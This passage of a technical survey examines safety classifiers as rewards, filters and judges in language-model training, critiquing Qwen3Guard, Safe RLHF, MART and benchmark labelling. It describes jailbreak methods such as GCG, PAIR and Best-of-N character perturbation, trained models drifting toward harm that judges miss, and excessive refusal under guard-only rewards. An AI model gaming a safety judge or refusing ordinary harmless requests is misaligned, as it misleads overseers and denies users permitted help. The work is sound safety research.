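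Alibaba took its training prompts from the harmful half of WildJailbreak, a public dataset of plain and disguised requests. Qwen3-4B wrote eight responses to each, and Alibaba dropped every prompt whose responses were all safe or all unsafe. This left about 13,700 examples for thinking mode and 6,700 for direct answers. The filter avoids wasted groups, at least at the start of training, but it removes the attacks that succeeded all eight times.

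In the formulas below, h is a helpfulness score from WorldPM, a reward model of human preferences.

| Qwen3Guard's labels | Guard-only reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning or answer | 0 | The lower of −10 and h |
| Safe, but a refusal | 1 | The lower of −5 and h |
| Safe, and not a refusal | 1 | h |

Both formulas apply to the reasoning as well as the answer, so a model that works out a bomb recipe in its reasoning and then declines to share it still gets the lowest reward.

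In one of the report's examples, a user asks, supposedly for a thriller, how to make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental. The original Qwen3-4B described a cover-up and a mechanism hidden in the staircase. After hybrid training, the model wrote about the character's motives, red herrings and the consequences of the crime.

Suppose WorldPM scores the unsafe plot 4, a flat refusal −1 and the harmless advice 2. The hybrid rewards are then −10, −5 and 2. Their average is −4.33, so the advantages are −5.67 for the unsafe plot, −0.67 for the refusal and +6.33 for the harmless advice. Without the harmless advice, the average is −7.5 and the refusal's advantage is +2.5. The hybrid reward therefore favours refusing over doing harm, but discourages refusing once the model produces a better answer. Under the guard-only reward, the refusal and the advice both receive 1, so training does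 not favour the advice over the refusal.

Alibaba trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, a relative of GRPO that also compares responses within a group. The test set had 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Because Qwen3Guard had supplied the reward, Alibaba used WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, to count the safe responses. All figures are percentages.

| Mode and training | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusals | Arena-Hard (chat) | AIME25 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | GPQA (science) |
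|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, original | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 26.4 | 41.7 |
| Direct, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 42.0 |
| Direct, hybrid | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Thinking, original | 43.8 | 59.0 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 55.9 |
| Thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 46.7 | 53.1 |
| Thinking, hybrid | 83.4 | 97.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 47.5 | 51.2 |

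Guard-only training made the model refuse excessively in both modes. Its scores on maths, coding and science tests barely dropped, since the questions don't look dangerous. A developer who checked only safety and these benchmarks could have mistaken the guard-only model for a success. The hybrid model was far more usable and did better at chat, though its science score fell by 4.7 points in thinking mode.

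The hybrid model's measured safety depends on the judge. In direct mode, WildGuard classified 1.9% of its responses as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B classified 13.5% as unsafe, about seven times as many. The report's summary of the results cites WildGuard's figures.

This gap existed before training but was smaller. Qwen3-235B found 1.5 times as many unsafe responses from the original model as WildGuard did. The two judges nearly agree on the guard-only model because almost all its responses are refusals, which are easy to judge. They disagree about responses that engage with a harmful request without plainly fulfilling it, and the hybrid reward encourages such responses.

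Qwen3-235B may be too strict, or the trained model may have learned to put harmful content in forms that both Qwen3Guard and WildGuard miss. A version of Qwen3-235B helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, so one might have expected it to agree with the reward more closely than WildGuard does. Alibaba's treatment of controversial content could be a third cause. The guard-only formula counts it as not safe, whereas the hybrid formula penalises "unsafe" content, and the report does not specify whether that includes controversial content. Human labels on a sample of the disputed responses would help settle the matter, but the report has none. Until such labels exist, 86.5% is the more prudent figure.

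Every training prompt was harmful, so the hybrid reward's refusal penalty applied only to refusals of harmful requests. *DeShortcut-Align* rewards such refusals. Alibaba's penalty makes sense for the thriller, where the user might accept harmless advice. It makes less sense when someone asks how to produce a nerve agent, because a plain refusal is probably the best response. Any safe-looking answer with a helpfulness score above −5 would earn more than that refusal.

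The published refusal rate appears to combine harmful and harmless prompts, since no whole number of refusals out of 210 gives 96.6% or 5.3%. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. The hybrid model gave some kind of answer to at least 94% of the harmful ones. Its safety therefore depends on how well Qwen3Guard can tell harmless engagement from real help, which is harder than recognising a refusal, as the audit of WildGuard's labels showed.

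### Harm as a cost with a limit

Alibaba fixed the penalties of −10 and −5 in advance. Another approach is to set a limit on harm and adjust the penalty during training to enforce it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this idea from safe reinforcement learning to chatbots in *Safe RLHF*. They trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm, where a cost above zero means a response is harmful. The chatbot is trained to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit.

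Let R be the average helpfulness reward and V the average cost minus the limit, so that V is positive when the model breaks the limit. The training problem, called a Lagrangian, is

min over the model, max over λ ≥ 0, of −R + λV

The multiplier λ sets the price of harm. Training alternates between updating the model at the current price and updating the price:

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × V

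In the third round of training, Dai and colleagues started with λ at 1, a step size α of 0.04 and a limit of −3. V is the average cost minus the limit, so an average cost of −1 gives a V of 2 and raises λ to 1.08, while an average cost of −5 gives a V of −2 and lowers λ to 0.92. The model update gives helpfulness a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ ÷ (1 + λ), so at λ = 3 cost counts three times as much as helpfulness. Once the model is safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness gets more weight, which reduces the pressure to refuse everything.

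The limit applies to the average cost, so nine responses at −5 and one at 15 would meet a limit of −3. Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be harmless, but adopted the average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that.

People supplied the labels for both models. A data company tested about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who reached 90% accuracy. These workers marked each response as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. Separating the two made the task easier. Annotators agreed on 69% of helpfulness judgements and 67% of safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

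Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot with little safety training, for three rounds. The share of its responses that the workers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model as much more helpful. The team then compared the moving multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the moving multiplier.

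They also tried replacing the cost model with a plain safety classifier and using its raw scores as the cost, but this was much less effective at reducing harm. They argue that training needs the safe and unsafe labels to detect when the model has broken the limit, and the rankings to determine which way to improve. Training a classifier only on labels does little to make it rank one unsafe response as worse than another.

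### A ready-made judge as the cost

A later paper, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), disputes that explanation and argues that the rankings distort the cost model's scores. When the model compares two safe responses, it has to score one as more harmful, and this can push a safe response above zero. Five responses give five safety labels but ten comparisons, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses.

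Pandit and colleagues also found that Dai and colleagues' older cost model reacted to keywords. For example, it flagged a reply telling a novelist that a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. Of 1,000 responses, the cost model passed only 94 as safe, while Pandit and colleagues' own classifier passed 786. Human experts agreed with about 91% of each model's "safe" verdicts, so the cost model wrongly flagged at least 628 safe responses.

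Pandit and colleagues replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that a large enough penalty keeps the excess as small as one likes, but in practice they chose a moderate value by trial, so the proof doesn't guarantee the result. People judged their chatbot less harmful than the Safe RLHF one on 677 prompts and more harmful on 455, with 40 ties. They had changed the training data, the cost model and the penalty together, so the comparison doesn't show whether labels alone make a better cost. They also trained their own classifier on 2,500 examples that people had labelled, rather than using an existing one.

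Other projects reuse human labels less directly. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a finished cost model published by Dai and colleagues to a very small language model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to chatbots that read images, again with a cost model trained on people's preferences.

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) comes closest to using a ready-made classifier in this role. Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, using two judges not trained for the task. One was Jev, and the other was a general 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose answer probabilities served as scores. Han aimed to keep harmful help below 10% of responses to harmful prompts and refusals below 10% of responses to harmless ones. Each limit had its own multiplier, which rose after every step by half the difference between the judge's estimate and the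 limit.

This setup failed at first, partly because the Qwen judge ranked responses well but overestimated refusals. Its average probability of refusal was 0.18, while the true rate was 0.02. With a limit of 0.10, the multiplier would rise by 0.04 per step, or 3.2 over an 80-step run. It actually reached 2.8, so training heavily penalized refusals, which were already rare, and had little effect on harm. A judge with an excellent AUROC can still have this fault, because AUROC depends only on the ranking. To demonstrate this, Han cubed Jev's probabilities wherever the limits used them, which turns 0.2 into 0.008 but leaves the ranking unchanged. The limit on harm then appeared to be met from the start, and its multiplier fell to zero. After training, 12.2% of responses to new harmful prompts were harmful, compared with 7.5% using the original probabilities.

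The second failure occurred because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 − (1 + λ) × the probability of harm. If two responses have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, their rewards are 0.9 and 0.5 when λ is 0, and their advantages are +1 and −1. When λ is 4, their rewards are 0.5 and −1.5, but their advantages are still +1 and −1, so raising the penalty for harm has no effect on these responses.

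Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found a related problem in tests on driving, maths and a simple grid game. When developers add the reward and the costs together before standardising, changing one multiplier also alters the relative weight of everything else. They instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the multipliers.

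Han used this solution, correcting the judge's probabilities with a few hundred labelled training responses. After training, 4.8% of responses to new prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% with ordinary GRPO and 7.6% with the uncorrected judge. A larger language model both supplied the labels for the correction and measured the results, which could have biased them in the method's favour. However, a correction based on another model's labels worked about as well, and the corrected judge also came out ahead on 200 responses labelled by a human annotator. Instructing the original model to decline harmful requests, without any training, reduced harmful responses to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of harmless test queries, compared with 4% for the trained model.

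Han's judges are not guard models like Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard's probability of "unsafe" could fill the same role, but it would need the same kind of correction. If the average calibration gap of 0.049 that Lee and colleagues found for Llama Guard 3 were all in one direction, a 10% limit could in practice mean anything from about 5% to 15%. Correcting the classifier once on the original model's responses might not be enough. Han found that the judge's error on harm shifted as the trained model changed, and had to collect the labelled responses throughout a training run.

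## How classifiers select and label training data

Developers also use a classifier's verdicts to choose or label training data, without turning them into rewards. The table shows four ways to do this and what happens when the classifier is wrong.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Effect of a miss | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering fine-tuning data | Prompts with written responses | The examples that pass as safe | The model learns to imitate a harmful response | The model loses a harmless example |
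| Best-of-N selection | One prompt and N responses | The response with the lowest harm score | A harmful response can win | The best answer can lose to a blander one |
| Labelling preference pairs | Two responses to one prompt | One chosen and one rejected response | Training can favour the harmful response | Training can discourage a good response |
| Filtering pretraining data | Web pages, papers and other documents | A smaller collection | The model still learns from a harmful document | The model loses useful knowledge |

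### Filtering examples before fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate written responses. Suppose a developer has 100,000 of them, of which 5% are harmful, and a classifier that flags 90% of harmful responses (its recall) and 5% of harmless ones. It flags 4,500 of the 5,000 harmful responses and 4,750 of the 95,000 harmless ones. The developer deletes all 9,250, leaving 90,750 responses, of which 500, or 0.55%, are harmful. This cuts the harmful share to about a ninth of its original level, but fewer than half of the deleted responses were harmful.

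If harm is rarer, the same classifier still deletes more than 5,000 responses, and a larger share of them are harmless.

| Harmful share before | Harmful responses deleted | Harmless responses deleted | Harmful share of deletions | Harmful responses kept | Harmful share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 49% | 500 | 0.55% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 100 | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 10 | 0.01% |

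In the last row, a person checking the deletions would have to read about 56 responses to find one harmful one.

This is why a classifier's published precision can be misleading. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 chatbots, reports that Llama Guard 3 has a precision of 0.947, a recall of 0.931 and a false-alarm rate of 4.0% on English responses. These figures imply that about 43% of the test responses were harmful. On a dataset with 5% harmful responses, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 0.55.

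Classifiers are also likely to wrongly flag harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, which a chatbot needs to learn when not to refuse. For Llama 3, Meta collected "borderline" prompts that look like adversarial ones but deserve a helpful answer. An example of this type is a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend. A filter that deleted such examples would undo this work. But Meta also found that the quality of safety data mattered more than its quantity, which is a reason to accept some wrongful deletions.

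Most of the data for Llama 3's safety fine-tuning came from people working for outside vendors. Meta found errors and inconsistencies in it, particularly where the safety policy was subtle, and built AI-assisted annotation tools to help check it. Models wrote additional adversarial prompts, a classifier assessed the tone of refusals, and people edited some of the rewritten responses. Meta's account does not name Llama Guard as a filter for this data. However, Meta trained Llama Guard 3 partly on examples it had collected for fine-tuning Llama 3. Both people and Llama 3 helped clean the classifier's training labels. For users' prompts, the human labels were slightly better, especially in borderline cases.

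Harmless data can also weaken a chatbot's safety training, so even a perfect filter for harmful text would not be enough. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small safety-trained chatbot on school maths problems and nearly quadrupled its attack success rate. A safety classifier would correctly pass all of those problems. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes a filter for data that weakens safety training, which compares examples' representations inside the model with those of safe and unsafe reference examples, and uses the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 only to measure the result.

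### Picking the safest of several responses

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N responses to a prompt and the judge picks the one it scores as safest. The developer can show that response to the user or train the model on it, as Touvron and colleagues at Meta did in Llama 2's rejection sampling. They also used their safety reward model to decide, for each example, whether to apply context distillation. In this technique, the model writes a response with an extra instruction to be safe, and is then trained on that response with the instruction removed from the prompt.

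The benefit depends on how well the judge ranks a particular model's responses. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) built a small judge, called a probe, from the chatbot's internal activity. The probe applies a linear classifier to each layer at the last token of a response, then weights and combines the results into one score. It was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a preference dataset from the Safe RLHF project. Best-of-N selection with this probe lowered the average share of unsafe responses from 41.1% to 25.1% for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 38.4% to 36.3% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

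Average accuracy is a poor guide to how well a judge will select among several responses, because only the top-scoring response is chosen. If the judge confidently rates one harmful response out of sixteen as safe, that response can outscore fifteen sound refusals.

### Labelling preference pairs

Developers often train on preference pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no separate reward model. If a classifier labels the pairs and gets the order wrong, DPO trains the model to favor the less safe response. A safe-or-unsafe label can't rank two responses that are both safe or both unsafe, and such pairs made up 82% of Llama 2's safety pairs. To rank those, the developer needs a probability or some other score.

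Deng and colleagues reduced the influence of doubtful pairs. They had the chatbot write several responses to each safety prompt and used their probe to arrange them into pairs. During DPO, the probe scored each pair again and turned the two scores into a confidence:

confidence = exp(α × r_chosen) ÷ (exp(α × r_chosen) + exp(α × r_rejected))

Here r is the probe's score and α controls how sharply the confidence responds to a gap. If α is 1 and the scores are 2 and 1, the confidence is 0.73. Training then gives a weight of 0.73 to the original order and 0.27 to the reverse. Equal scores give each order half the weight, so the pair teaches no preference, and if the rejected response now scores higher, the reverse order gets more weight. (The published formula assigns the two weights the other way round, which would favour the rejected response and is presumably a slip.)

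On the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO with the original dataset left 25.7% of responses unsafe on average. Using pairs that the probe built from the model's own responses lowered this to 22.8%, and adding the confidence weights lowered it to 21.4%. Most of the gain came from the new pairs. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the full method left 24.6% of responses unsafe, hardly better than the 25.0% from supervised fine-tuning alone.

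The probe method's main advantage is that it needs relatively little computation, about twice as much as supervised fine-tuning. Repeatedly sampling new responses and scoring them with a full reward model brought the smaller model's rate of unsafe responses down to 17.1%, but took about 690 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning. All these percentages are averages across two classifiers, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, which often disagreed. On Anthropic's test prompts, Llama Guard 2 labeled 13.7% of the final 7-billion-parameter model's responses unsafe, while MD-Judge labeled 27.6% unsafe. Human labels on a sample would be needed to tell which classifier is more accurate.

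### Removing documents from pretraining data

Classifiers built for conversations may be a poor fit for pretraining data, the large collection of documents a language model learns from before any fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), then tested how many of the unsafe pages various classifiers flagged. Llama Guard 3 flagged 10% of the pages scoring 1 or more and 26% of those scoring 3 or more. The team's own filter, which takes the higher of the scores from a Qwen model and a small text classifier, flagged 95% and 75%, respectively.

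Part of this gap comes from differing definitions of harm. Under the team's rules, a page scores 1 for a word like "damn" and 2 for a sarcastic remark, and neither is among Llama Guard 3's categories of harm. The comparison also measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini rather than with people. To help choose its models, the team did use human scores for a sample of 128 pages, which revealed many false alarms. One Llama model gave a score of 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

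Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data to see how filtering affects a chatbot. They then gave each model the same safety training and afterwards fine-tuned it on maths problems. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the responses.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
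| Also mildly unsafe pages, rewritten as educational text | 33.6% |
| Also refusals based on the worst pages | 25.1% |
| Also moral lessons based on those refusals | 20.0% |

Deleting every unsafe page from the training data made the model slightly easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Rewriting the material worked better than deleting it and did not lower average scores on general benchmarks.

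Filtering was more successful when the aim was to keep a model from learning specific facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models that anyone can download and retrain. The first stage flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model had extracted from relevant research papers. It flagged 8.42% of roughly 410 million pretraining documents.

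The second stage is a small text classifier that checks the documents the first stage picked out. Its training labels came from experts, who had curated the research papers, and from a Llama model, which labelled a sample of web pages. The classifier sorts documents by subject matter, so it can remove one that gives no harmful advice.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to delete too much rather than too little. In their main experiments, they filtered most of the training data using only the list of terms. The list includes "coronaviruses" and "inactivated vaccine", so it would delete an ordinary news article containing both. Where they used the classifier, they deleted any document that scored above about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together would have removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and kept about eight out of nine that the list alone deleted. Building and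 running the two-stage filter on all the data would have added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Accuracy on questions about the targeted biology fell from 36.3% without filtering to 24.4% with the list of terms alone, which is roughly chance. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 44.9% to 43.2%, but stayed at 44.8% when the classifier restored some flagged documents in the final phase of training. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text. But they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering does little against a user who can supply it.

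The two studies are easier to reconcile if what a model knows and how it behaves are separate problems. A model can't recite a laboratory method it never learned, but it can probably compose a scam or an insult from ordinary language.

### When selection repeats

A filter that runs once over a fixed dataset makes a fixed number of mistakes. The 500 harmful responses in the worked example remain 500 however long training lasts, because they were written before the filter ran and don't adapt to it. When the classifier's judgments serve as a reward, the model being trained keeps writing new responses and can drift towards those the classifier wrongly approves. A later section covers this drift.

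Sampling several responses to the same prompt gives the classifier more chances to miss a harmful one. If a model always responds harmfully to a prompt and the classifier misses 10% of harmful responses, a single sample has a 10% chance of adding a harmful example to the training data. With ten samples and independent misses, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The prompts that the model handles worst therefore contribute the most errors.

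In *MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) repeated selection over four rounds. They made an attacker and a defender from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and began with about 1,700 adversarial prompts written by people. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts similar to those that had worked before, and the defender responded. *MTSA* (2025), a later project on multi-turn attacks, uses MART as a baseline.

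Llama 2's safety and helpfulness reward models, not Llama Guard, then selected the training data. Prompts that drew responses with low safety scores went into the attacker's training data, and responses that scored high enough for both safety and helpfulness went into the defender's. The best thresholds were 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness. A curt refusal to write a tweet calling everyone in San Francisco a drug user scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was excluded. By the last round, there were few useful new responses, so the team sampled several per prompt and picked at random from those that passed both thresholds.

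People judged the final model but did not approve the selections. The table gives the percentages of responses that the safety reward model and the human annotators rated unsafe.

| Prompts and judge | Before MART | After MART | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompts, reward model | 31.4 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Meta's prompts, people | 17.2 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic's prompts, reward model | 26.7 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
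| Anthropic's prompts, people | 12.1 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

On Meta's prompts, unsafe responses fell by 85% when rated by the reward model but by only about 54% when rated by people. The reward model overestimated harm before training and underestimated it afterwards, when it must have missed at least 40% of the responses that people rated unsafe. One would expect this pattern if four rounds of selection had favoured unsafe responses that the reward model missed.

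The other figures weaken that explanation. The reward model missed at least 49% of ChatGPT's unsafe responses, although ChatGPT had never trained on the reward model's selections, and on Anthropic's prompts it still overestimated harm after MART. The reward model may be bad at recognising the subtler harm that remains in a fairly safe chatbot. Ge and colleagues point out that it ranked the chatbots in the same order as the annotators did, but a developer without the human labels would still have greatly overestimated the improvement.

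Training examples can also be selected because a classifier misjudges them. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained a text generator to rewrite labelled examples in several languages. Rewrites that the classifier misjudged became the chosen responses in preference pairs, and those it judged correctly became the rejected ones. The generator learned from these pairs to produce harder examples, and the classifier then trained on the ones it had got wrong. The resulting classifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, outperformed larger ones by about 10% on average.

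This method assumes that a rewrite keeps the label of the original. If the generator turns a harmful request into a harmless one, a classifier that passes it is correct, but the procedure records a mistake. Selecting for mistakes therefore also selects for wrong labels, and the data needs further filtering before training.

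## How often the verdicts agree with human labels

Every use of a safety classifier in training depends on how well its verdicts match human judgement. Developers measure this on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe, mostly by people.

### Scores on standard benchmarks

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares classifiers on seven sets of English responses. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF contain answers to risky questions, and XSTest contains answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Another set includes the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

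| Classifier | Average | SafeRLHF | HarmBench | BeaverTails | Aegis 2.0 | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 70.7 | 45.2 | 84.5 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 67.5 | 42.5 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 63.7 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 59.3 |
| WildGuard | 79.9 | 64.2 | 86.3 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 83.6 | 70.5 | 87.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 84.0 |
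| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 82.4 | 64.2 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 86.4 | 93.7 | 77.3 | 83.3 |

Alibaba reports an average of 83.9 for Qwen3Guard-8B, using whichever of its two modes scored better on each benchmark. The other classifiers had only one mode, so Qwen3Guard-8B's single-mode average of 83.6 is the fairer comparison.

An F1 score doesn't show whether a classifier tends to miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a rerun of five of these tests in which Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of the harmful responses and WildGuard caught 72.3%. Their overall accuracy was closer, at 76.0% and 82.6%, because both correctly labeled most of the harmless responses as safe. On Meta's own English test, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of harmful responses. The classifier is the same, so the difference must come from the responses and the policy behind the labels.

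F1 also depends on how common harm is in the test set. In BeaverTails, 57.4% of the responses are harmful, so a program that flagged every response would have 57.4% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 72.9. Both Llama Guards score lower than that, although they are more useful.

Newer classifiers have barely raised the top score. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) compiled results on six of the seven sets, excluding the reasoning set. WildGuard, from 2024, averages 81.4 on these six. Of the 2026 classifiers, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 averages 80.2 and Shieldstral 82.5, while gpt-oss-safeguard, from late 2025, averages 80.9. HaloGuard 2.0, a small classifier from the company Astroware, has the highest average, 83.63, followed by Qwen3Guard with 83.57.

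That lead is doubtful because Lenin and colleagues built part of their training data from an earlier version's errors on the same six benchmarks. They excluded the test items themselves, but still aimed the training at what makes the tests difficult. They also took the rival scores from other reports, which may have used different test items. HaloGuard 2.0 leads on only two benchmarks, HarmBench and SafeRLHF, where Lenin and colleagues tested 400 and 5,978 responses. The GuardReasoner paper, whose scores for WildGuard match Alibaba's exactly, lists 602 and 2,000 responses for those benchmarks.

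### Wrong labels and different policies

A classifier can disagree with a benchmark label and still be right. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, describe a response that tells a user how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. The dataset labels it safe, which they consider a mistake because their policy forbids false information that could harm the public. The label would be correct under a policy limited to violence and crime.

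Liu and colleagues, who built GuardReasoner, tried to measure how much wrong labels matter. They had three annotators relabel the cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with a benchmark, and showed the annotators GuardReasoner's verdict and explanation. They reported an agreement rate of 93.8% and settled the remaining cases by majority vote. The table shows F1 scores before and after the corrections.

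| Classifier | SafeRLHF, original labels | SafeRLHF, corrected | Five benchmarks, original | Five benchmarks, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 44.4 | 47.5 | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.0 | 69.4 | 77.0 | 80.5 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 70.0 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 87.0 |

On SafeRLHF, correcting the labels raised GuardReasoner's score by 10 points and Llama Guard 3's by only 3, so the gap between them grew from 26 points to 33. Taken at face value, these results mean that wrong labels explain very little of Llama Guard 3's poor score.

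But the procedure favours GuardReasoner. The annotators had just read an argument for its verdict, which probably made them more likely to accept it. They also reviewed only the cases where its verdict differed from the label, so corrections could raise its score but never lower it. Wrong labels that matched its verdicts went unchecked, and many of these may have counted against Llama Guard 3 when it was right.

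Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of their classifier against their own safety policy. They judged 66.6% to be real errors, 19.4% wrong labels and 18.1% policy disagreements, with some errors counted in two categories. This review also covered only one classifier's errors. By contrast, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar review of the company's earlier prompt classifier and concludes that nearly all of the false alarms were real errors. If about a third of a good classifier's recorded errors are open to dispute, a difference of a point or two between the leading classifiers means little.

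Qwen3Guard's two modes differ only in how they treat "controversial" content, so they show how much policy alone can change a score. On Aegis, a set of prompts with strict labels, the 8B model scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's more permissive moderation set, it scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. The Qwen team found that policies vary less for responses than for prompts, perhaps because some benchmark designers label borderline prompts safe and rely on the chatbot to answer them safely.

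SafeRLHF is one of the response sets where strict mode helps, by about 6 points. Results from BeaverDam, an older classifier trained on BeaverTails labels, also suggest that SafeRLHF's labels follow a particular policy. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 25 models, BeaverDam scored highest on both BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which come from overlapping teams, but only 58.4 on HarmBench. Training on one team's labels evidently helped more on that team's tests than on others.

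Agreement also depends on which examples are chosen. Suleymanov and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 180 responses from SafeRLHF data and found an F1 of 88, about twice the usual figure. The sample is small, and a different mix of mild and severe harm could account for much of the difference.

Strict labels probably contribute more than wrong labels to Llama Guard 3's score of 45.2, since most of its errors are misses. How much each contributes is unknown because none of these audits reviewed Llama Guard 3's errors. The cause matters to developers because a classifier with a narrower policy than theirs needs new instructions or training labels, while one that misapplies the right policy needs to become more accurate.

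### The "coin flip" study

The most pessimistic result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which concludes that judges do only slightly better than chance on responses to deliberate attacks.

The researchers tried 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests on four chatbots: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen-3-32B. They used five attacks. Direct prompting sends the plain request repeatedly. GCG adds a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly swaps them to make the chatbot more likely to comply, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores to guide the swaps. Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 versions with random character changes and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each failure.

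A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every response, and people labelled only responses it had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and paid outside annotators to label another 4,272. The scale ran from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. Annotators rated whether the chatbot was trying to comply, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the outside labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

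Four other judges, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier, were tested on a sample of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their average accuracy was 57% in the paper's text but 53% in a figure caption. Accuracy varied with the chatbot and the attack. On direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of the larger Gemma's.

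A better threshold would not have fixed this. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE, slightly worse than random, to 0.64 for GCG.

Combining the judges didn't help much either. The researchers measured agreement as

agreement = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of judges that call a response harmful. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split 0.19 and an even split 0. For several of the 100 requests, agreement was close to 1 but the verdicts were mostly wrong. When the other three judges were all wrong about a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. Votes among models, which supplied most of Qwen3Guard's labels, therefore need checking against human labels, however one-sided the votes are.

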